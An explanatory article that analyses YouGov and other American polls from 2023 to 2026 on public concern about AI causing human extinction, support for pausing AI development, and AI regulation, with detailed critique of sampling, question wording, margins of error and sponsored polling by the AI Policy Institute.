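# YouGov's polls on AI extinction risk, pauses and regulation

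## The April 2023 polls on the pause letter and human extinction

YouGov is an online polling company that ran its first online surveys in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the United States in 2006, according to its description of its methods. Since April 2023 it has asked Americans and Britons whether they worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, whether developers should pause or slow their work, and whether governments should regulate it. Clients paid for some of these polls, and YouGov lets clients decide whether and how to publish the results. The first two polls, in April 2023, were YouGov's own.

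The polls were prompted by an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Its letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk signed the letter, and so did the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market, though many people thought the request was broader than it was.

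### How YouGov builds a sample

YouGov recruits its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join to take online surveys, and chooses which members to invite to each survey. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports that members earn 500 to 1,000 points for a short survey and can exchange 55,000 points for $50 in cash, so a short survey pays less than a dollar. For a probability panel, the pollster picks people at random from the whole population, usually by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and nobody can volunteer.

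People who volunteer for surveys differ from the public at large, and YouGov tries to correct for this in two steps. The first is sample matching. According to YouGov (2024), the company draws a random "target sample" of the population, then surveys one or more panel members with similar traits to each person in it. The second step is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, race, education, past vote and other traits. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll from June of that year, the weights ranged from 0.08 to 5.7, so one respondent counted about seventy times as much as another. Matching and weighting can correct imbalances in traits that YouGov has measured, but they can't do much about other differences between people who join survey panels and people of the same age, schooling and politics who never would.

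Published polls also carry a margin of error, the range within which a result would usually vary through random sampling alone. YouGov gives a margin of about three percentage points for 1,000 respondents. The American polling company Gallup objects that the standard formula requires the probability that any given person ends up in the panel, which nobody knows for an opt-in panel. The stated margin is probably best treated as a minimum, because it doesn't include errors that come from the wording of a question or from who joins the panel.

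### The poll of 3 April

Twelve days after the date on the letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults three questions. The first was how likely they thought it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". The two "likely" answers were chosen by 27% and 30%, and the two "not likely" answers by 14% and 9%, while 15% were not sure. Another 6% thought AI was already more intelligent, according to the labels in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of such polls by the research group AI Impacts.

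YouGov then told respondents about the letter. It said that over a thousand technology leaders had signed it, and that they wanted a worldwide halt of six months or more in work on some large AI systems because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It asked whether respondents would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported one, a total of 69%. Another 9% somewhat opposed it and 4% strongly opposed it, a total of 13%, and 18% were not sure.

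YouGov's last question was how concerned people were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of respondents, 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% were not sure.

The magazine Reason later reported that almost 70% of respondents had endorsed a six-month pause, but did not mention what YouGov had told them about the letter beforehand.

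These figures come from more than 20,000 respondents, so the sampling error is less than a percentage point either way. Within days, readers on AI risk forums and elsewhere raised doubts about the polls, nearly all concerning the questions. The pause question cited a thousand technology leaders in favour of a pause and nobody against it, which may well have made people more likely to agree. Respondents had also just read about "profound risks to society and humanity" when they reached the extinction question, so an order effect (a change in answers caused by earlier questions) might have raised that figure too.

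Another objection is that the word "concerned" is ambiguous. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) gives the fullest account of this problem. Respondents might take the question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone could reasonably answer "very concerned" on the second reading. The 46% may therefore combine quite different opinions.

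### The second poll as a test of the first

YouGov responded with another poll within the week, on 7–11 April, of 1,000 adult citizens. YouGov says it incorporated some of the feedback from social media and the press. It dropped the question about AI becoming more intelligent than people and moved the pause question after the extinction questions. It now began by asking how likely the end of humanity was, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned respondents were about it. It then asked about nine possible causes, including AI. For each cause, it first asked how likely it was, then asked about concern only if the respondent had not called that cause impossible.

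The answers barely changed. This time 18% were very concerned about AI and 28% somewhat concerned, for the same total of 46%. YouGov (2023) got 43% when it repeated the question that November. In the April repeat, 10% thought it impossible that AI would end the human race. The matching 46% totals are decent evidence that the talk of "profound risks" did not cause the first result. They are weaker evidence that question order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and some of the changes could have cancelled out. Removing the alarming preamble should lower concern, but asking people to consider the end of humanity over four time horizons might well raise it.

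80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might reduce such risks, discussed this second poll in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023). The group suggested that, "if we take the results at face value", with 46% of the public concerned it could perhaps worry less about sounding like science fiction.

AI, at 46%, ranked fifth among the nine causes listed. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. Below AI were an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). It is unlikely that a quarter of Americans seriously worry about an alien invasion, which suggests that people readily say they are "somewhat concerned" even when they have little worry.

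A second sign of this is that 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race before YouGov named any cause, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war presumably fears extinction, and YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general claim that contains it. Naming a threat seems to raise the number of people who say it concerns them, and every version of the extinction question names AI.

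The poll also bears on the ambiguity that Elsey and Moss describe, because YouGov asked about likelihood and concern separately. The two figures were close for AI, which 44% thought at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46% were concerned about. For an act of God, they were 62% and 42%. AI ranked fifth in concern but seventh in likelihood, behind asteroids. So respondents were not simply using "concerned" to mean "likely", and what they meant by it seems to have varied between threats.

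### Three wordings of the pause question

YouGov randomly split the second sample into three groups to test whether the one-sided preamble had produced the 69%. In the first group, whose question didn't mention the letter, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. In the second, which got the original wording, 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it. The third group read the original wording plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits". In that group, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

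That slightly overstates the result. A third of the sample is about 333 people, and the margin of error for a comparison between two groups of that size is seven or eight points, or closer to nine after weighting. The bare wording and the original differed by four points, so the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from about minus five to plus thirteen points. To detect a true four-point difference reliably, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people for each wording. The first poll had nearly three times as many respondents as that would require, but they all got the same question. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the preamble created the majority. With no arguments on either side, supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, and when YouGov put the bare question to 2,000 citizens in June, the result was almost the same, 56% to 20%.

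The 61% is harder to explain, because that group read the same wording that 69% had supported a few days earlier. Chance is not a good explanation, since the drop was eight points and the margin of error on the 61% is about six. Restricting the sample to citizens changes the population only slightly. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came soon after the letter's release, so some of the early support may have been a reaction to the news. If so, most of that reaction wore off within a week or so, since support for the same wording had fallen only one more point by June. Question order is another possible explanation. People who had just rated nuclear war, pandemics and seven other ways for humanity to end may have found a pause in AI development less pressing than people who had not. Opposition rose from 13% to 19% while the unsure share hardly changed, which looks more like people reconsidering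 than losing interest. But YouGov did not randomize the question order, so the two explanations cannot be separated with these data.

On 14 April, Elsey and Moss of the think tank Rethink Priorities provided an independent check. They surveyed 2,444 American adults through Prolific, an online pool of paid survey-takers, kept only those who passed attention checks, and used a statistical model to project the answers onto the whole population. Their pause question said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and that other technology leaders disagreed. Elsey and Moss estimated 51% support and 25% opposition, and attributed the lower support to their more neutral framing. Another possible explanation is that they counted 20% as neutral, while YouGov offered no neutral answer. Some of the people who told YouGov that they "somewhat" supported a pause might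 have chosen a neutral answer if they could. Leaving out everyone who did not take a side makes the polls easier to compare.

| Poll | What respondents read first | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Supporters' case | 20,810 | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | about 333 | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' case | about 333 | 61% | 19% | 76% |
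| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both cases | about 333 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | Both cases | 2,444 | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | Nothing | 2,000 | 56% | 20% | 74% |

The first poll, which the press quoted, is the outlier on this measure. The others suggest that between two thirds and three quarters of Americans with a view favoured a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development, though respondents may have understood that phrase differently. Their support may not have been firm. When YouGov ran a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in July, 49% supported a "legally enforced" pause, according to AI Impacts.

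### How likely people thought extinction was

Rethink Priorities' larger contribution was to ask more specific questions than how "concerned" people were. In YouGov's second poll, 17% had called extinction by AI very likely and 27% somewhat likely, but the question set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future. Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely". When respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

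In response to a separate question, about 72% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI of any kind, and fewer than 10% said they worried a lot. So most of the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned cannot have worried about it a lot in daily life. Pollsters would say the issue had low salience, meaning that people took a side when asked, but it did not matter much to them compared with other things.

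Elsey and Moss tried to check whether respondents were hiding their fears to avoid seeming unhinged. They asked what share of the population people thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents called it that likely themselves. The gap might reflect a little underreporting, or people may just be bad at guessing what others think.

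A harsher view is that most respondents had no opinion and made one up on the spot. There is some evidence for this. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First offered Americans six options for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. Rethink Priorities' June follow-up, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked for a probability by 2100, and AI Impacts gives the median there as 15%. Opinion did not rise fifteenfold in under three months, so much of the gap must come from how the two firms asked. But in the April polls, people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more inclined to support a pause, and invented answers would not normally be so consistent. Many people may have been generally cautious about AI without having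 a particular probability in mind.

### Insincere answers and the age gap

All of this assumes that respondents were trying to answer honestly. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that, at least for some groups. It argues that opt-in panels attract "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys to collect the reward. In February 2022, Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said they were, as did 24% of people who identified as Hispanic, although the true figure rounds to zero.

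Pew then tested one of YouGov's own findings. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. In January 2024, Pew asked 5,140 members of its probability panel the same question and found that 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. Pew also found that 23% of young adults opposed abortion being legal in most circumstances, compared with 48% in YouGov's sample.

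YouGov's chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, largely conceded the point. He told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its quality standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, that it should have excluded about half of that group, and that YouGov had since tightened its checks. But he defended the general method, arguing that a random poll isn't very random either when only 2% of people respond. The political scientist John Sides (2024) also sided with YouGov in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, noting that opt-in polls had been more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. He advised being wary of any single finding that depends on a small subgroup answering a sensitive question truthfully.

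The overall 46% is fairly safe from this criticism, because bogus responses mostly distort estimates of rare opinions. Undark cites a Pew estimate that 4 to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls are bogus. If 7% of YouGov's respondents were bogus and all of them ticked "concerned", 42% of the rest would still have been concerned.

The age gap is more vulnerable to insincere answers, which Pew finds are most common among young adults. In the second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. If sincere young people were no more concerned than the oldest group, and the whole gap came from people who say yes to everything, such people would have to make up about 43% of the under-30s. That figure is not absurd given Rivers's admission about the December poll, but nothing shows that YouGov had also relaxed its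 standards in April.

A better reason to doubt this explanation is that people who say yes to everything would also have said yes to nuclear weapons, which would have pushed young adults' concern there to around 80%. YouGov found no age difference on nuclear weapons or on world war. Random clicking does not explain the gap either, since it pulls answers towards the middle and could not by itself lift 30% to 60%. Some of the gap may still be spurious, because it was about as wide for alien invasion and asteroids as for AI. Rethink Priorities, using a different pool of respondents and attention checks, also found that belief in extinction by AI fell with age. In its June follow-up, however, the youngest adults (18 to 24) were the most likely to reject the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

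An online panel might also misjudge concern about AI because its members spend so much time online. In YouGov's poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them, so a panel with too many keen users of technology would overstate concern. But Rethink Priorities (2023) found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent ones, and that weighting the sample by internet use made little difference to the estimates.

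## The extinction question repeated in the United States, 2023 to 2026

YouGov kept asking the extinction question after April 2023. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race fell from 46% to 36% by the end of 2024, then rose to 45% by the spring of 2026.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned | Where the question appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
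| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | Last of three, after the pause question |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | Among nine possible causes of extinction |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% | Short daily poll |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 39% | Long survey on AI |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% | Long survey on AI |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% | Long survey on AI |
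| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | Long survey on AI |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | Last of 30 published questions |
| September 2026 | Americans, by ideology | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | |

The September figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. They aren't enough to calculate the national total, which also depends on moderates. If liberals, moderates and conservatives were equal in number, the total would be about 48% if 38% of moderates were concerned, the same share as independents in the spring, and about 53% if moderates fell halfway between the other two groups. The national figure was therefore probably around 50%, but this estimate is too rough to show a further rise.

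These readings come from rather different surveys. The first poll and the one in November 2023 covered all adults, while the others left out non-citizens, which should matter little. The question's position in the survey could matter more. In the spring 2026 survey, which YouGov published as *AI* (2026), respondents rated ten harms drawn at random from a list of fifteen that included deepfakes and the loss of privacy. The last published question before the one on extinction was whether they trusted military leaders or AI more with decisions about deadly force. YouGov also asked 55 unpublished questions, whose subjects are unknown.

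Asking about a list of harms might well make people more worried. But that can't explain the recovery by itself, because YouGov also asked about fifteen harms in March 2025 and found only 37% concerned about extinction.

The share who were unsure also varied, from 11% in the November 2023 daily poll to 18% in spring 2026. The pattern was the same among Americans who gave an opinion, with 53% concerned in the first poll, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026.

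### Which changes are larger than chance

YouGov publishes a margin of error of ±3.8 percentage points for its spring 2026 survey of 1,099 people. For an evenly split simple random sample of that size, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,099), or 2.96 points, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95% of samples. But weighting makes an estimate less precise. The survey's weights had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809, which widens the margin by a factor of √(1 + 0.809²) ≈ 1.29. The weighted sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 664 people.

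A comparison between two polls must account for the error in both. Two margins of 3.8 points combine to √(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points. Some of these surveys have margins nearer 4, so a change needs to be at least about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

By that standard, the rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June is borderline. YouGov (2025) reported it as an increase, which is probably right, because the survey before March also found a low figure. Pooling the two low readings gives 36.5%, with a margin of about 2.7 points. June's figure is 6.5 points higher than that, and a difference of 4.7 points would be enough to meet the standard.

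The rise from 36% to 45% is clear, while the difference between 46% and 45% is negligible. The earlier fall, between April 2023 and December 2024, is also clear overall, but it happened in drops of three or four points, none of them convincingly larger than chance would produce.

The lowest and highest of eight readings will differ by chance even if opinion never moved. Allowing for this raises the gap needed to suggest a real change to about eight points for polls of this size. The ten-point fall and the nine-point recovery both exceed that.

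The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society moved in a similar way. It was 42% in March 2024, according to YouGov (2024), fell to 34% that December, then rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and was 46% in spring 2026. This similarity makes it less likely that the dip in the extinction series was a fluke. It also suggests that answers to the extinction question reflect people's general mood about AI as well as any specific belief about extinction. The share who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, did not recover in the same way. It was 63% in April 2023 and 54% in spring 2026.

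### Different people, same total

The overall share was similar in 2023 (46%) and 2026 (45%), but its age makeup changed. In April 2023, the share was 60% among adults under 30 and 30% among those aged 65 and over. By YouGov's spring 2026 survey, the gap had disappeared, with the figures at 43% and 44%. The samples of each age group are small, with margins of error of seven to nine points, but chance can't plausibly explain the loss of a 30-point gap.

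Older people may have become more worried as AI became more familiar, but the fall among the young is harder to explain that way. YouGov's tighter checks on respondents since December 2023 may have contributed by removing insincere answers that had inflated the figure for the under-30s. If so, part of the fall in overall concern during 2024 reflects better data rather than a change of opinion, though probably only a small part. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so a 17-point drop among them accounts for only three or four of the ten points by which the total fell.

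Some differences between groups remained in 2026. Hispanic Americans (27%) and black Americans (25%) were more likely than white Americans (14%) to be very concerned. In December 2024, YouGov found that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of the public.

### The split between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, liberals and conservatives in the United States were about equally concerned about AI causing human extinction, at 42% and 45% according to YouGov. A differently worded YouGov poll of registered voters that summer found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a summary by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023).

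By September 2026, concern among liberals had risen 19 points to 61%, while concern among conservatives was unchanged at 44%. The liberal increase is well beyond sampling error. A group of about 300 people in a typical YouGov sample has a margin of error of roughly seven points, so a change between two polls would need to be about ten points to be statistically significant.

Democrats and Republicans differed even more, by 24 points, on a broader question. In YouGov's poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Those risks can include lost jobs, surveillance or the power of technology companies, so a Republican who is unconcerned about those might still worry about extinction.

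The *Economist* poll came just after a series of alarming statements from the AI industry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

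There are signs of the political split some months before these warnings, so the warnings may not have caused it. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. On the extinction question itself that spring, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, with independents well below both. A four-point gap between groups of that size could easily be chance.

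The news outlet Politico also polled more than 2,000 adults in September, during or after the same run of warnings. It found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These majorities on both sides contrast with the results of the *Economist* poll. The safest reading is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

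### Other wordings

The national figure depends just as much on the question. YouGov, polling for Yahoo in October 2025, asked 1,770 adults how likely various futures for AI were (summarised in Android Central, 2025). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and Jain (2026) described the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September. Across these polls, Politico's poll and YouGov's own variations, the share of Americans who worry about extinction, or expect it, ranges from 16% to 73%.

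| Poll | What respondents had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the (up to three) likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
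| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) almost certainly takes its figure from Politico's poll, which appeared the same day, 16 September, and whose result Landymore rounds to "about two thirds". "Fear" is a loose description, because Politico's respondents were judging how big the chance was, and someone can see a moderate chance of a disaster without being afraid of it. The 63% includes everyone from people who saw a moderate chance to the 17% who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

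Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest of these figures, and its wording is the easiest to agree with. A "potential threat" to survival does not have to come true, whereas YouGov asks about AI actually causing the end of the human race. Timing may also have raised Quinnipiac's figure, since its poll was published after the September warnings and YouGov's 45% dates from the spring. But YouGov's September figure was only 61% even among liberals. Unless moderates were far more worried than liberals, which seems unlikely, the national figure on YouGov's wording was well below 73%. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in how the two pollsters find respondents.

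Respondents to two of the polls were asked whether disaster was "likely", and the results differed by 26 points. The Yahoo poll's phrase, "destroy humanity", is vaguer than extinction and could cover the collapse of civilisation. Some of that poll's respondents may also have agreed with whatever was put to them. 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 53% thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have called both likely. The two views are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still destroy humanity, but it is doubtful that so many respondents had reasoned that way.

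Making people choose among threats has the opposite effect. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Of these, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. AI came fifth, with 16%. Only 2% picked an alien invasion, although 25% had said in April 2023 that they were concerned about one. When a question limits the number of answers, most casual worry disappears, and that seems to be true of AI as well as aliens.

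The partisan difference also reversed on the list, where 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. One likely reason is that respondents had three picks, and 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans.

YouGov's question about "a technology" produced 41%, four points less than the question about AI a few weeks later, even though "a technology" includes AI. The difference is within the margin of error, but it fits the pattern of 2023, when naming a particular threat seemed to raise concern.

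### Concern and priority

The main objection to treating these results as a mandate is that none of the questions measures salience, meaning how important voters consider AI relative to other issues. Jain makes this objection using The Argument's poll, in which 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The poll found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

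The phrase "Don't care" in Jain's title goes further than the data. Two places on a list are not many, and a voter who thinks AI may kill everyone one day could still put the cost of living and health care first because those problems are here now, or because they doubt that any politician could do much about AI. But if 25 of the 27 percentage points of voters who expected extinction did not rank AI in their top two, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and made AI a priority. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how important people considered the issue.

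In spring 2026, YouGov asked about fifteen possible harms from AI. Misleading deepfakes worried people most, with 63% very concerned. The reinforcement of social biases worried them least, but 37% were still very concerned about it, compared with 18% for the end of the human race. YouGov asked about extinction in a separate question, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is wide. Brian O'Neill, the computer scientist who commented on Quinnipiac's September poll, likewise said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. But in the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

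One reply to Jain is that voters' priorities can change quickly. The Argument's interviews finished three months before the September warnings, and an issue that 6% of voters ranked highly in June could be near the top of the list by autumn if AI dominates the news. Concern about extinction has sometimes changed fast, by about six points between March and June 2025. But people can be concerned about an issue without making it a priority, and the effect of news coverage can fade as quickly as it appears, as may have happened with the pause letter in April 2023. To show that AI had become a priority, a pollster would have to repeat The Argument's ranking after September and find that more than 6% of voters ranked it highly.

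## American polls on slowing and regulating AI, for the AI Policy Institute and others

In the summer of 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) began paying YouGov to poll Americans about AI. Daniel Colson founded the think tank to argue for government oversight of AI, mainly to prevent catastrophes. Its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, says the field lacks an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI will use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. It also concedes that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

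These were sponsored polls, meaning that the paying client also had a say in what YouGov asked.

### The July 2023 poll

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for AIPI on 18–21 July 2023. AI Impacts keeps the fullest record of the questions. The last column below shows the share left after subtracting the two sides.

| What voters considered | For, or agree | Against, or disagree | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
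| "We should go slowly and deliberately", against "We should speed up development" | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", against doing both "more quickly" | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Whether it would be good for AI progress to be "stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |
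| A federal agency regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" | 82% | 13% | 5% |

The same voters answered all of these questions in the same week, so the fall from 82% to 49% in the first four rows must come from differences between the questions. Most people would want anything risky done "slowly and deliberately", and agreeing to that doesn't commit them to a particular policy, whereas somebody would have to carry out a legally enforced pause. The AI Policy Institute led with the 72% and kept the pause result for a second release, where it described support as "about half of voters".

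Two figures in the launch release do not match the record. The release says 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists 72% to 12% on one question and 82% to 8% on another. AIPI seems to have taken one number from each, which turns a ratio of six to one into nine to one. The release also gives the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in its opening lines and 86% in its list of findings. The 83% is probably a mistake, since the answers were 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which add up to 86%.

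Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), the first press report, cited 86%. The campaign group PauseAI cited 83% on its page *Polls and surveys* and credited the poll to YouGov without mentioning AIPI.

### Why 76% and 46% are compatible

AIPI also said in its launch release that 76% of voters believe AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". When YouGov asked its own question about extinction three months earlier, only 46% of respondents said they were concerned. The Hill repeated the 76% figure in AIPI's wording in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

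According to AI Impacts, however, the voters had said how concerned they were about such a threat, not whether they believed in it. Of those polled, 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not at all concerned. AIPI added the first three groups together and reported the total as the share of voters who believed in the threat. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* called these voters "worried", which was closer to what they had been asked than AIPI's description was.

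Most of the gap comes from the answer scale. YouGov's question offered "not very concerned", which 23% chose in April. AIPI's question had no such option, so a voter with a slight worry had to pick "somewhat concerned" or "not at all concerned". Adding the 23% to YouGov's 46% gives 69%, not far from AIPI's 76%. Counting only AIPI's "extremely" and "very" gives 43%, compared with YouGov's 46%. The share who were not at all concerned was almost identical, 17% in April and 18% in July. The two polls probably measured much the same opinion, but AIPI drew the line between concerned and unconcerned in a different place.

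### The September 2023 poll and the missing "not sure"

YouGov's second poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), on 2–6 September 2023, surveyed 1,118 voters. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models (publishing them so that anyone can run or modify them) and 23% supported it. The other 30% took no side.

AIPI noted that it had simplified the question, at "a slight cost of technical precision", because most respondents probably would not know about model "weights", the learned numbers that make a model work. That was reasonable, but the need to simplify supports the objection that such polls ask about things people have never considered. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before answering, and those arguments may have been all that many of them knew about the subject.

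In the same poll, 71% said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and "we should err on the side of caution", while 29% said that too much caution would make us miss out on the benefits. These add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as unsure, but 30% of voters had no view on open-sourcing, and it is unlikely that all of them had a view on this. If 30% had answered "not sure" and the rest had split in the same proportions, 50% would have chosen caution and 20% the other option. If instead all of the unsure voters chose caution because they had to pick a side, only 41% really held that view. The cautious option also combined two claims, and a voter could accept one without the other.

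The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published the September results in two batches, six days apart. The second, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, reported that 73% of respondents thought AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology and 11% did not. Both releases led with large majorities, but AIPI also linked to the full results, so it is fairer to accuse it of selective emphasis than of hiding unwelcome answers.

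### Who fielded the later polls

AIPI's releases credit YouGov with the fieldwork for those two polls only. AIPI ran its next poll, of Californians in October 2023, with the campaign group Encode Justice. AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* (2023) describes the respondents as coming from a "web panel". Its *AIPI Toplines* (2025), from January of that year, and *New Polling* (2026) use similar terms and do not credit YouGov either. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June, using opt-in panels supplied by another company, Cint Exchange.

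AIPI's trends are hard to interpret because it changed polling suppliers. In July 2023, 62% of voters polled through YouGov were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% of likely voters polled through Cint in June 2026. The difference could reflect a small decline in concern or a different pool of respondents.

YouGov has also done fieldwork on AI for clients that are not campaign groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote its own questions for a YouGov survey of 1,601 Californian adults. Respondents wanted government to require safety tests for the most advanced AI systems.

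### The dispute over wording

People argued most about AIPI's questions in 2024, over its polls on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. YouGov had no part in those polls, but the objections apply equally to the AIPI polls it fielded.

The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) told voters that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable "if their models cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". The question then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worry that such laws "will hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest". Of those polled, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Although the question included both sides' arguments, its description of the bill is flattering, because few people would defend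 a company that took no precautions and caused a catastrophe.

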